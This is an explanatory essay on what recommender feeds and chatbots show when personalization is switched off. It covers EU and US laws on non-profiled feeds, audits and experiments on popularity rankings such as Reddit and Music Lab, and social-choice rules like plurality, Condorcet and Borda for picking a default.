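# Popularity as the Default When an AI System Stops Personalizing

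## What a system shows when it stops personalizing

A recommender system is software that chooses which videos, posts, songs or products a person sees, usually based on data about that person, such as what they watched before and whom they follow. Chatbots that run on language models (programs that produce text) can tailor their answers in a similar way once they have stored facts about a user. When a system lacks such data or is not allowed to use it, it often shows whatever most people chose or preferred.

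Since August 2023, TikTok has let users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) switch personalization off. According to TikTok's *An update on fulfilling our commitments under the Digital Services Act* (2023), the For You feed, the app's main stream of videos, then shows videos popular where the user lives and around the world. Search returns popular results from the user's region in their preferred language. The Following and Friends feeds still show videos from creators the user follows, ordered by date. In *Our compliance with the Digital Services Act*, Madeline Moncrieff (2023) called this option "Popular feed" and put TikTok's European audience at 134 million people.

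TikTok did not define "popular" in either announcement. The word could mean most viewed, most liked or most often watched to the end, over the past hour or the past month. The company also had to decide how many local videos to mix with worldwide ones.

### Terms

*Personalization* means using data about a person to choose output for them. A *default* is what a system does unless told otherwise. TikTok's switch greatly reduces personalization but doesn't end it, because the app still needs the user's rough location to show what is popular nearby and their language to filter search results.

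A *popularity ranking* orders items by how many people chose, watched or approved them. It is one kind of *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one choice or ranking. Elections use aggregation rules, and so do friends who settle on the film that nobody in the group hates. The friends' rule can give a very different result from counting favourites.

A *value choice* is a decision that the facts leave open, that benefits some people over others, and that people can defend only by saying what or who matters. Many engineering decisions are not value choices. If two sorting programs return the same list and one is faster, timing them is enough to choose between them, and nobody loses. But whether a viewer in Lisbon should first see the day's most-watched video in Portugal or in the world is a value choice. Measurement can identify the two videos, but it cannot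 determine which should come first. Portuguese creators do better under one option than the other, and anyone defending either option has to appeal to something like the worth of local culture or of a shared global one.

### When personalization stops

A system most often has to do without personalization when a user is new and has no history, which engineers call the cold-start problem. TikTok was already showing new users popular videos before European law required it to offer a way to turn personalization off. Moncrieff mentions an existing feature, Refresh, that gives a user a new set of popular videos "as if the user has just signed up".

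A user may also opt out, as in the European case, or a law may forbid personalization for a whole class of people, whatever they would prefer. In both situations the company may well have the data but must not use it. Language models also have chats without memory, where the user has logged out or turned off stored memory and the model has only the current conversation to work from. Sometimes a system gives everyone the same public answer, such as a summary at the top of a results page or a reply on a city's information screen. Data about individuals would not help much there, because people with different needs all read the same text.

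The longer one of these occasions lasts, the more the default matters. A new TikTok user who gets a bad first guess swipes past a few videos, which gives the system data to personalize with. A fourteen-year-old under a legal ban on personalization may get the default every day for years, and a public answer never adapts to anybody.

### How a popular answer comes about

A recommender gathers a pool of candidate items, estimates how likely the user is to respond to each in a way its designers count (finishing a video, liking it, buying the product), and sorts the pool by that estimate. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Edward Davila, a federal judge in California, described the feeds of TikTok, YouTube and Meta along these lines: algorithms use watch history and other data to suggest content predicted to engage the user. Let p(u, i) be the estimated chance that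 user u finishes video i. If the system has no data on u, a natural estimate is the average over the n people it does have data on, (1/n) Σ p(v, i), where v runs over those n people. Sorting by that average is a popularity ranking. Suppose that 50 of 100 past viewers finished a football clip, 30 finished a cooking clip and 20 finished a clip in sign language. Every new user then gets football first, cooking second and sign language last. This can happen without anyone at the company deciding to favour the majority. It is enough to keep the same objective, remove the personal data and assume that newcomers resemble past users. However, the platforms told Davila's court that human employees had chosen the objective of maximizing engagement.

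A language model builds a reply one small piece of text at a time rather than sorting a catalogue. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, given the words so far. Those probabilities come from training on a very large body of text, where common continuations earn high probabilities, and from later training, including on human feedback about which answers people prefer. The company that runs the model may also add standing instructions. If the conversation or a stored memory includes the fact that the user is vegetarian, that fact is among the words so far and shifts the probabilities. Without such a fact, everyone who types the same request for a dinner recipe gets a reply drawn from the same probabilities, and the likeliest dishes appear most often. Those dishes are the model's default, even if no one ever wrote it down. TikTok described its fallback in an announcement,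 but an outsider has to ask a language model the same question many times and look at the replies to find its default.

### What the law requires in place of a personalized feed

The rule behind TikTok's switch is Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. It applies to very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, these companies must provide, for each of their recommender systems, at least one option "which is not based on profiling". The EU's data protection regulation defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things such as a person's interests, behaviour or location. Article 38 doesn't otherwise specify what the option should contain, so companies can choose. TikTok put popular videos in its main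 feed and date order in its Following feed.

*The effect of the Digital Services Act (DSA) on recommender systems* quotes reporting by Luca Bertuzzi of Euractiv that Christel Schaldemose, the European Parliament's lead negotiator, had proposed that personalization be off unless people opted in. The proposal failed, but the duty to offer an alternative survived. As Bertuzzi described it, even Schaldemose's proposal concerned whether personalization is on by default, not what people see when it is off.

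In *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), Amazon asked the EU's General Court to annul its designation as a very large platform or, failing that, to exempt it from having to offer an option not based on profiling. The court dismissed the action in November 2025. A Dutch court had already ruled on Meta's version of the option in *Bits of Freedom v Meta*.

It is harder to establish whether the feed behind the switch matches the company's description. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audit reports under the Act, from late 2024, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. The auditors had followed a standard with roots in financial auditing, which relies on inspecting documents, questioning staff and watching a procedure at a given moment. Those techniques can confirm that a switch exists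 but are poorly suited to finding out how a feed behaves over weeks of use. The paper also cites an earlier finding that TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34 percent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. That finding is a reason to treat TikTok's 2023 description of its popular feed as a statement of what the company intended.

California has gone further, though only for minors. Its Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act of 2024 (SB 976) forbids platforms to give anyone under 18 an "addictive feed" without a parent's verifiable consent. Public.law's *Health and Safety Code section 27000.5* defines a feed as addictive if it recommends, selects or prioritizes multiple pieces of user-made or user-shared media based on information provided by the user or otherwise associated with the user or their device. There are exceptions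 for search terms that the platform does not keep linked to the user, for creators the user expressly asked to see, and for the next item in a series, as long as video and audio do not autoplay. According to Legalfina's copy of the Act, *Section § 27000*, the ban applies through 2026 only when a company actually knows that the user is a minor. From 1 January 2027, it applies unless the company has reasonably determined that the user is not a minor.

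Under that definition, a list of the world's most-watched videos is lawful because it depends on what other people watched. A random list or one that editors compiled is also lawful. The California Attorney General points out that young users can still search, follow or block particular sources, and see a chronological feed, but this does not require a platform to choose date order over popularity. A feed of what is popular *nearby* is harder to classify. Location is information about the user or the device, and the exception that seems to fit best covers only information that is not persistently associated with either. TikTok's European fallback might therefore need changes before TikTok could show it to minors in California.

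One clause of SB 976 comes close to prescribing a default. It lets a verified parent require that the feed a child sees on opening the app use no information from or about the child other than age. This clause too only restricts what the feed can use, without specifying a replacement. Read literally, it rules out even posts from accounts the child follows, since a follow is information the child provided. The exception for creators the user asked to see is part of the definition of an addictive feed and isn't repeated here. A worldwide popularity ranking would be allowed. It would be odd if the legislature had meant to favour globally popular posts over posts from a child's own friends, but the literal wording has that effect. YouTube challenged the default provisions as unconstitutionally vague but did not obtain an injunction. Another clause bars companies from degrading a service because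 a parent used these controls, except as the Act requires, so a company that showed a blank screen instead would be taking a legal risk.

The courts have so far left the feed rules in place. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, challenged the whole Act, but on 9 September 2025 a federal appeals court largely sided with California in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, an opinion by Judge Nelson (2025). The appeals court newly blocked only one provision, which would have let parents hide the number of likes on posts, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation*. California may therefore restrict feeds that follow a child's own behaviour but may not, for now, enforce the rule about hiding how popular each post is.

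Meta, TikTok and Google then sued separately over their own feeds. On 5 August 2026 Davila refused to block the rules. The companies had argued that a personalized feed is their own speech, but Davila found that it was "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* that Davila distinguished this from content moderation, because deciding to bar self-harm videos is a value judgment and ranking by engagement is not. The mirror argument does not apply to a popular feed, which shows users what interests other people. Whether a ranking is speech is also a separate question from whether it involves value choices, since a ranking can convey no message and still bring some people what they want and others what they don't.

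Later in August, Davila also declined to suspend the rules during the companies' appeal, as MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reported. The companies asked the appeals court in September to suspend them, and California filed its answer in early October, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026).

The digital rights group EFF sides with the companies, arguing on behalf of users. In *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, Mackey (2026) writes for the group that SB 976 deprives teenagers of tools they rely on to use the internet fully, and that it prohibits them from receiving recommended content from other users. The statutory definition is narrower, since it excludes recommendations that use no data about the teenager. But the complaint still has force against the likely replacement, a list of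 what everybody else is watching, because a teenager with an uncommon interest may find little about it there.

In September 2026 California added a second law, AB 1709, which will bar platforms from offering "addictive" features to users under 16 from January 2027. Lecher (2026), in *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*, lists infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations among those features. Stanciuc (2026), in *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s*, describes the feed provisions as a ban on ranking content by a minor's own history and profile, which makes compulsory for one age group the alternative that Europe's Article 38 only requires to exist. On that description, this law too would let platforms rank content by other people's choices. Meta, Google and TikTok filed three suits in the first week of November to stop the law before it takes effect.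 Lecher reports that Meta, in its complaint, accuses the state of making itself "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech".

New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act also requires parental consent for users under 18. The state's attorney general released the final rules on 28 July 2026, and they apply from 25 January 2027. As Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* (2026) summarizes them, they cover platforms whose monthly users spend at least 20 percent of their time on addictive feeds, over any six-month period. A feed is addictive if it selects media based on information persistently associated with the user or device, or on the user's earlier interactions with such media. New York's officials have come closer than anyone else to describing what would replace a personalized feed. The bill's justification, on the New York State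 Senate's site, gives chronological feeds as an example of what minors may still see. LI Life Politics' *AG Proposes Rules Restricting Children's Social Media Use* reported that, under the earlier draft rules, minors would see content only from accounts they follow or otherwise select, in a set sequence such as date order. The definition in the final rules, as Inside Privacy gives it, is looser, because a platform that showed every minor in the state the same list of most-watched videos would be using neither persistent information about the child nor the child's past behaviour.

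So these laws restrict one method of choosing what to show and mostly let the company pick the replacement. The drafters may have had a good reason for this. Meta already accuses California of acting as an editor when the state merely removes a method, and a statute that required a particular replacement would be far more open to that charge. In practice, product teams will decide what millions of children see, and a popularity ranking is cheap, already built and, on most readings of the laws, legal.

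### Other things a system could show

Instead of ranking by popularity, a platform can show posts from followed accounts by date, hire editors to choose items, show items in random order, leave the page empty or ask the user a question. These fallbacks differ in who decides what is shown and in how much information the system needs.

| What appears | Whose judgment decides | What the system has to know about the user |
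|---|---|---|
| Most popular worldwide | Everyone whose choices the platform counts | Nothing |
| Most popular nearby | People in the same area | Location, often language |
| Followed accounts, newest first | The user, plus whoever posts most often | The list of follows |
| Editors' picks | The editors | Nothing |
| Random order | Nobody, once someone has chosen the pool | Nothing |
| Empty page with a search box | The user | Nothing until the user types |
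| A question | The user, within the answers on offer | The answer |

Officials in California and New York mention date order as the alternative, but it gives a new user who follows nobody an empty screen, so a platform that adopts it still needs a fallback for the first visit. A platform can also leave the page empty on purpose. In 2023, YouTube began leaving the home page bare for some users who keep their watch history off, and invited them to search. This suits people who don't want to be profiled and people who arrive knowing what they want.

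Most of these fallbacks have a rough counterpart in a language model. A developer can write a standing instruction for a type of question, much as an editor picks a front page. The model can ask what the user needs, lay out several answers, or decline to choose. Date order, the one familiar fallback that depends mostly on the user's own past decisions, has no equivalent because a model has no list of sources the user chose to follow. The developer's judgment and other people's preferences therefore have more influence on the answer.

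The statutes leave the company to decide what a system shows a person it has no data about. Anyone who sets or reviews that default, in a feed or a chatbot, therefore has to explain why the system shows what it does rather than something else, and who is better or worse off as a result.

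## Deciding whose choices count and what counts as a choice

Suppose a music service has 1,000 users. Over a month, 700 of them play song X twice each, and the other 300 play song Y six times each. Y is more popular by number of plays, 1,800 to 1,400, but X is more popular by number of listeners, 700 to 300. Both counts are accurate, and no further measurement will settle which song is more popular.

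The period and the population counted can also change the winner. Suppose Y came out yesterday, so all its plays fall within one day, while X's are spread evenly over 30 days. In a count of the last day alone, X has about 47 plays from at most 47 people, and Y wins on both measures. If the service instead counts people over the full month, X is the favourite overall, but Y is still the favourite in Portugal if 250 of its listeners live there and only 150 of X's do. "Most popular" has no definite meaning until someone decides whose choices count (the *counted population*), which behaviour counts as a choice (the signal), how much weight one person's repeated choices get, and what period the count covers.

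### Four decisions behind a count

A service can count the choices of everyone it has data on, which gives a total that a small group cannot easily swing. Or it can count only people who resemble those who will see the default, since their choices are probably better evidence of what the viewers would want. These groups can differ a good deal. A popular feed for Californian teenagers could rank videos by what adults watch or by what other teenagers watch. Europeans who see TikTok's popular feed have switched personalization off, but many of the views that make a video "popular" presumably come from people who left it on and watched what the algorithm picked for them.

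An online music experiment shows how much popularity can depend on who is choosing. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, compared three rounds in which visitors to a website could listen to and download the same 48 songs by unknown bands. The first two rounds drew similar, mostly young American visitors, and the songs' average popularity ranks in those rounds correlated at 0.93, where 1 means a perfect match. The third round drew an older, more male and more international group, and its correlation with the second was only 0.52. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half of six of the eight charts in the second round but came fifth and sixth on the two charts in the third.

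The counted population can also include machines. In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen and Sood (2026) studied downloads of Python packages (ready-made pieces of code) and had to remove downloads by programs that automatically copy the catalogue. When a language model is trained on human feedback, the people counted are the annotators who judge its answers.

Designers must also decide which signal counts as a choice. Plays are plentiful and easy to record, but a video that starts automatically can be counted as played even when the viewer dislikes it. Ratings and votes record opinions, but only from people who bother to give them. Comments measure attention, including angry attention. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, displays four figures for each project, and Shen and Sood explain why they are not interchangeable. A fork, a copy that someone else can develop further, shows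 that people are building on a project but not that they endorse it. A long list of open issues can mean heavy use or neglect. Watching a project is a clearer sign of interest, but few people do it because it brings notifications. Stars are the usual measure of popularity, although some users give them as bookmarks and others to support the author. Stars can also be bought, and Shen and Sood bought 50 for each of 25 projects. A signal that requires money or effort, such as a purchase, is harder to fake, but it gives more influence to people with more money or time.

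Counting every play has a real argument behind it. Someone who plays a song six times probably cares about it more than someone who tries it twice, and a count of people ignores that difference. Counting each person once gives everyone who took part an equal say and makes it harder for a few devoted fans to capture the chart. A service can also compromise by capping the number of plays it counts from one person. In the example, the winner then depends on the cap:

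| What the service counts | Song X | Song Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every play | 1,400 | 1,800 | Y |
| At most five plays per person | 1,400 | 1,500 | Y |
| At most four plays per person | 1,400 | 1,200 | X |
| Each person once | 700 | 300 | X |

The service cannot determine from the data whether to stop at four or at five. Even the last row gives no weight to people who did nothing the service records. In the first two rounds of the music experiment, at least half the participants downloaded no songs (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006, *Supporting Online Material for Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability*). The download charts therefore reflected only the other participants' choices.

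When choices are counted over a short period, new items can rise and the ranking keeps up with the news. But the ranking then reflects fewer people, those who happened to be online, so a coordinated group can change it more easily. A long period gives steadier rankings, but it favours items that have had more time to collect plays, and a song that listeners have since tired of can stay near the top. Companies rarely publish the period they use, so outsiders have to infer it from how a feed behaves.

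### What keeps a post on Reddit's popular feed

Reddit's r/popular feed is a working example of a popularity default. It gathers the most active posts from most of the site's user-run discussion communities and shows them in the same order to everyone, with or without an account. Reddit leaves out some communities, particularly those with adult content, and ranks the remaining posts by a "hot" score without publishing the full formula.

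In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied what goes into the ranking by recording the feed's top 100 posts every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023. They collected 224,121 snapshots containing 134,661 different posts and analysed a random sample of 10,000 posts. The sampled posts stayed in the top 100 for 6.1 hours on average.

They then estimated how each feature of a post was related to the odds that it would still be in the top 50 two minutes later, holding the other measured features constant. A post with twice as many votes in the last ten minutes had 161 percent higher odds of staying. The odds were 92 percent higher for a post with twice as many comments in total, and 19 percent higher for one with twice as many comments in the last ten minutes. A post twice as old had 39 percent lower odds. The feed thus seems to favour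 current activity while still giving some weight to what a post has built up over its lifetime.

With the other features held equal, a post with twice the score (upvotes minus downvotes) had 48 percent lower odds of staying in the top 50. Chan and colleagues suspect that score is correlated with something they did not measure, but r/popular is probably not a tally of votes. Posts with twice the share of toxic or moderator-removed comments had about 3 percent higher odds of staying in the top 50 and about 17 percent higher odds of staying in the top 10. This doesn't show that Reddit set out to reward hostility, since a ranking that counts comments regardless of their content could produce the same pattern.

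The researchers also counted the comments each post received in the two minutes after a snapshot. The number of comments fell fairly steadily from rank 2 to rank 80, and then sharply further down the feed. Posts near the top also drew a slightly larger proportion of toxic or removed comments.

Posts in high positions may get more comments because of what they are about. A post about a breaking story would draw comments almost anywhere, and those comments would help it climb. Chan and colleagues only observed positions and activity, and could not move a post to see what happened. Their statistical adjustments help account for the features they measured, but not for a good headline, a link from another site or the strength of competing posts. For the same reason, the audit can show that recent votes predict the results of Reddit's formula, but not that they are part of it. To establish cause,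 someone would have to randomly vary what people see.

### Whether a popularity count makes things popular

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this in the first two rounds of the music experiment, later known as Music Lab, which they reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers. Participants picked songs from a list of 48, listened to them, rated them and could then download them free. A random fifth saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song.

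The researchers divided this second group at random among eight "worlds". Download counts started at zero in each world, and participants saw only the counts from their own. This in effect released the same 48 songs eight times to interchangeable audiences. If popularity reflected only taste, the eight charts should have differed only as much as random samples of listeners do.

The two rounds differed in layout. In the first, songs appeared in a grid, shuffled for each participant. Salganik and Watts later reported that participants who saw the counts had about a 20 percent chance of listening to the most popular song at the time, and about a 7 percent chance of listening to one of average popularity. In the second round, songs appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, like a popular feed. The chance of listening to the top song rose to almost 50 percent, while the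 chance for a song in the middle of the chart was about 5 percent.

Downloads also became more concentrated. The researchers measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have equal shares of the downloads and approaches 1 when one song has nearly all of them. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 in the worlds with the grid and from 0.45 to 0.56 in those with the sorted column. It was 0.19 in the second round's comparison group, which saw no counts.

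The charts also differed from one another. For each song, Salganik and colleagues averaged the difference in its share of downloads between pairs of worlds. In both rounds, these differences were larger than those between random halves of the comparison group, which saw no counts. Sorting by popularity increased them by about half, though the increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The songs the comparison group liked best rarely did badly and those it liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

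In *Leading the Herd astray* (2008), a study with 12,207 participants, two of the same researchers tested the effect more directly by showing false download counts. Partway through, they gave the most downloaded song the count of the least downloaded, the second the count of the second to last, and so on. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though the very best songs eventually recovered. Participants also downloaded less music overall, so the false chart seems to have been worse at leading people to songs they wanted.

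Later experiments confirm the effect in some settings and not in others. The third round of Music Lab, with 2,930 participants, again found more inequality and unpredictability when people could see the counts. Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021), in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*, found the same with AI-generated pictures of imaginary hybrid animals. Separate worlds also developed distinct tastes, and the winning animals became more varied. A popularity count can therefore make tastes more similar within each audience even as different audiences diverge.

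Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli (2018), in *Songs of a Future Past*, found no such effect. They brought 1,107 people, nearly all university students, into computer labs, offered them ten songs from the 1960s, and gave them money to buy two. Star ratings and download counts had essentially no influence on which songs sold. Position on the screen did influence sales, as did a scrolling list that showed only three songs at first. Epstein and colleagues plausibly suggest that people with ten songs and plenty of time can try them all and don't need a shortcut.

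Shen and Sood also found that making software look more popular had no detectable effect on downloads three months later. They added stars to 100 of 622 new Python projects and, in a second experiment, raised the typical download count of other packages from about 20 to 100. The boosts were modest, and programmers have good reason to check a package before relying on it. Someone scrolling through a feed risks only a few seconds on a bad video and may have thousands to choose from, so their situation is much closer to that of Music Lab's participants than to that of programmers on GitHub.

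In a default feed, the order of items may matter more than the view counts shown with them. Epstein and colleagues cite an experiment by Hogg and Lerman in which an item's position had twice the effect of information about other people's choices. MIT News reported on a reanalysis of the Music Lab data, which concluded that the site's layout may explain as much of the unpredictability as social influence does. A company cannot avoid steering people just by hiding the view counts if it still sorts by them.

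However, van de Rijt (2019) argues in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* that an undeserved lead usually fades. This is the most serious challenge to the usual reading of Music Lab. A worse option can keep its lead only if newcomers choose it at least as often as earlier people did. Suppose 15 percent of people would choose it unprompted, but by chance 95 percent of the first group did. If newcomers settle halfway between their own taste and the crowd's, 55 percent of the next group choose it. If the two groups are the same size, its overall share falls to 75 percent. That smaller share influences the third group less, and the option's share keeps falling towards 15 percent.

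More generally, suppose a share q of people would choose the worse option unprompted, and a share s have chosen it so far. Each newcomer chooses it with probability (1 − w)q + ws, where w is the pull of the crowd. For any w below 1, s drifts back towards q, but the drift can be very slow because the excess s − q shrinks roughly in proportion to n^−(1−w), where n is the number of people who have chosen. With w = 0.5, as in the example, the excess halves each time n quadruples. With w = 0.9, n has to grow about a thousandfold to halve it. For a song, that growth may take place over years, but a typical post on r/popular has only six hours.

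Van de Rijt reanalysed the Music Lab data and found that, in 15 of the 16 worlds, a song's popularity correlated more strongly with its appeal to the comparison group in the second half of the downloads than in the first. He then ran a longer experiment with seven pairs of options, such as two pieces of music or two wallpapers, and gave the less preferred option in each pair a false lead. The preferred option eventually won every time.

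This is good evidence that people follow the crowd less than Music Lab suggests. But "better" here means what most people would choose independently, so the crowd corrects itself towards the majority's taste. Van de Rijt also limits the argument to situations where everyone can still consider the unpopular option, and explicitly sets aside cases such as limited shelf space. A popular feed is one of those cases, because few people scroll to the two-hundredth video, even if they would have liked it.

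### When popularity predicts what people will like

Cañamares and Castells (2018) make the best technical case for popularity in *Should I Follow the Crowd?*. They work out when a count of other people's choices is good evidence about a newcomer. They compare lists that are the same for everyone, and judge each list by the chance that a user likes the first item on it that is new to them. In the simplest case, the ideal list sorts items by the share of all users who would like them.

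A service doesn't know that share. What it has is a count of positive ratings, and before a positive rating can exist, someone has to like the item, come across it and decide to rate it. For an item i, the expected count is therefore proportional to

p(like | i) × p(seen | like, i) × p(rated | seen, like, i).

The first factor is the one the service needs. If the other two are the same for every item, they cancel out of the comparison, and sorting by popularity gives the best possible list for a user the service knows nothing about. This can hold even if most of an item's potential fans never find it and people rate things they like less often than things they dislike, as long as the chances of discovery and rating depend only on whether a person likes the item, not on which item it is. Good search tools and tips from friends bring discovery closer to this condition, while advertising moves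 it further away.

Counting likes can favor a song that newcomers are less likely to enjoy. For example, a service might have 1,000 users who rate every song they hear. If 100 have heard song A and 60 of them like it, while 500 have heard the heavily promoted song B and 150 of them like it, B has more likes. But a newcomer is twice as likely to enjoy A, if those who heard each song are typical of everyone else. Cañamares and Castells prove that when whether people rate an item doesn't depend on whether they like it, the right measure is the average rating. Here that is the share of raters who liked the song, which is 60 percent for A and 30 percent for B. An average from very few ratings is unreliable, so in practice a service has to adjust it towards a typical value until more ratings arrive.

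Standard tests tend to hide this failure. Researchers usually hold back some of a service's ratings and check whether an algorithm can predict them, but a heavily promoted song has many ratings in the held-back part too. On two well-known collections of film ratings, popularity scored about half as well as personalized algorithms, which is respectable for a list that ignores the user. To test how far such scores can be trusted, Cañamares and Castells assigned about 1,000 randomly chosen music tracks to about 1,000 people, and each person heard roughly 100. They asked each person whether they liked each track and whether they already knew it.

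The researchers first gave the ranking methods only the ratings of tracks that people already knew, which is roughly what a real service would have. Popularity did well by the standard test. But when they used people's opinions of the randomly assigned tracks instead, the most popular track was slightly less likely to please than a random one, and ranking by average rating did somewhat better than ranking by popularity. When the researchers rearranged the data so that discovery depended only on liking, popularity performed well on both tests, as the theory predicts. The experiment shows that a popularity ranking can pass the industry's usual test and still be no better than chance, though one experiment with music cannot show how often real services resemble the first case.

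Whether popularity is a good guide therefore depends on how people found the items, and a feed sorted by popularity makes that depend on rank. In the sorted column of Music Lab, the top song was about ten times as likely to get a listen as one in the middle. A service can partly correct for this by counting downloads per listen instead of downloads. Some evidence suggests that this signal is cleaner. In an analysis of Music Lab by Krumme and others, cited by Epstein and colleagues, the displayed counts influenced which songs people tried but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it.

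A rate has its own bias, because a song that only devoted fans open will have a higher rate than it would if everyone opened it. To avoid this, a service can show each item to some users picked at random and count only their reactions. Those users get a worse feed so that everyone else's can be more accurate, and the service has to decide how many users to include and for how long.

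## Choosing the rule that turns many preferences into one default

Once a company has decided whose choices count and what counts as a choice, it needs an aggregation rule to turn those choices into a single default. Social choice theorists, who study how groups can combine their members' preferences, have compared such rules since the eighteenth century, mostly for elections. The case for majority rule is strong when there are two options, but with three, the same preferences can produce three different winners depending on the rule.

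### Majority rule with two options

Suppose a video app must choose one of two clips to show everyone who has switched personalization off, and it has a record of which clip each of 100 users prefers. The obvious choice is majority rule, which picks the clip that more users prefer. May (1952) proved in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* that majority rule is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states as four.

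The rule must give a result for every possible combination of votes. It must also satisfy *anonymity*, which means that the result stays the same if two users trade votes. *Neutrality* means that the rule treats the two clips alike, so if every user switched sides, the result would switch too. *Positive responsiveness* means that gaining a supporter never hurts a clip, and that one extra supporter is enough to break a tie.

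Only majority rule meets all the conditions. By anonymity, the result can depend only on how many users support each clip and how many abstain. Suppose 40 users support each clip and 20 abstain. If all 80 supporters switched sides, the numbers would be the same, so the result would be too. But neutrality requires the result to reverse, and only a tie stays the same when reversed. If one of the abstainers now backs the first clip, positive responsiveness makes that clip the winner, and it remains the winner if more users back it. The clip with more supporters therefore always wins.

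None of these conditions depends on the merits of the clips, so people who disagree about the clips can still accept the rule. Anyone who wants a different rule has to give up at least one condition. If a service treats every play as a vote, a fan with six plays has three times the weight of a listener with two, which breaks anonymity. A company that replaces its current default only when two thirds of users prefer the new one breaks neutrality, because it favours the option already in place. That can be reasonable, as when a jury presumes innocence. Neutrality here concerns only how the rule treats the options, so the winning clip may still suit some users' values much better than others'.

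### Three options and three winners

Now suppose the app has three clips to choose from, and its 100 users rank them as follows.

| Number of users | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | A | B | C |
| 26 | B | A | C |
| 11 | B | C | A |
| 26 | C | A | B |
| 12 | C | B | A |

The *plurality rule* picks the option with the most first-place rankings. A has 25, B has 37 and C has 38, so C wins. Most people would call C the most popular clip, although 51 of the 100 users rank it last.

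The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet proposed comparing the options in pairs. A beats B by 51 to 49, because the 26 users who rank C first and A second prefer A to B, as do the 25 who rank A first. A also beats C by 51 to 49, and B beats C by 62 to 38, so the plurality winner, C, loses both of its comparisons. A is the *Condorcet winner*, meaning the option that wins all its head-to-head comparisons.

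Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda preferred to give points for each place in a ranking. With three options, the *Borda count* gives two points for first place, one for second and none for last. An option's score is therefore the number of times users rank it above another option. B wins with 111 points, ahead of A with 102 and C with 87.

The three rules use the same rankings but apply different standards for a good default. Plurality gives the largest group its first choice, however low everyone else ranks that clip. The Condorcet winner has the advantage that no majority prefers another clip on the list. Borda favors clips that many people rank fairly high. An engineer who sorts a feed by some total may never think of it as a voting rule, but An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, find that many machine-learning systems already apply such rules,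 often without anyone examining the values behind them.

Plurality and Borda differ only in how much a second place is worth. Give each clip 1 point for a first place, *t* points for a second and 0 for a last, where *t* is between 0 and 1. The totals are then

A: 25 + 52*t*  B: 37 + 37*t*  C: 38 + 11*t*

Plurality sets *t*, the value of a user's second choice relative to their first, at 0, and Borda sets it at one half. C wins only if *t* is below 1/26 (about 0.04), B wins from there up to 0.8, and A wins above 0.8. So C is the right choice only if a user's second choice is worth almost nothing. That is an odd assumption about the first video in a feed, though it might be true of a song to play at a wedding.

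Borda has a weakness too, since it can reject a majority's first choice. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Three people rank blue first, red second and green last, and the other two rank red first, green second and blue last. A majority prefers blue, but Borda picks red by 7 points to 6. The paper counts this as a fault, and as a reason to worry about the usual way of training language models on human feedback, which behaves much like Borda. But red is nobody's last choice, while blue is the last choice of two people in five. Red is the better compromise if the three blue supporters would be almost as happy with it. Otherwise the result is bad for the majority, and the rankings don't show which is the case.

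### What the system asks people

Plurality is easier to defend than the example suggests when only first choices are available. In *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, Goodin and List extend May's four conditions to any number of options and prove that plurality is the only rule that meets them all when each person names one option or abstains. An app that records only each user's favourite clip has the numbers 25, 37 and 38, which aren't enough to show that C would lose to A.

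Goodin and List defend plurality for cases where people's single choices are the only information available. They do not defend asking for just one choice, which hides conflicts among people's full preferences without resolving them. They take the ballot as given because, in an election, changing how millions of people vote is much harder than changing how a few hundred officials count. A platform has less of an excuse for accepting that limit, since it designs its own buttons and can ask a sample of users to rank several clips.

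A like button lets users like any number of clips, so ranking by likes resembles *approval voting*, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable. Goodin and List prove a similar theorem for approval voting, with a slightly stronger anonymity condition. In the example, though, any of the three clips can win, depending on how many clips each user likes. If all users like only their first choice, C wins with 38 likes. If they all like their top two, A wins with 77, ahead of B with 74 and C with 49. If only the 25 users who rank A first also like their second choice, B wins with 62.

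### Random ballot and maximin

Plurality, Condorcet's method and Borda can all leave the same minority without its favourite every time. The *random ballot* draws one user at random and shows that person's first choice. In the example, A would appear 25 percent of the time, B 37 percent and C 38 percent. A group of 5 percent of users would see its favourite 5 percent of the time. Users also have no reason to misstate their favourite, because a ballot matters only if the system draws it, and it then decides the result.

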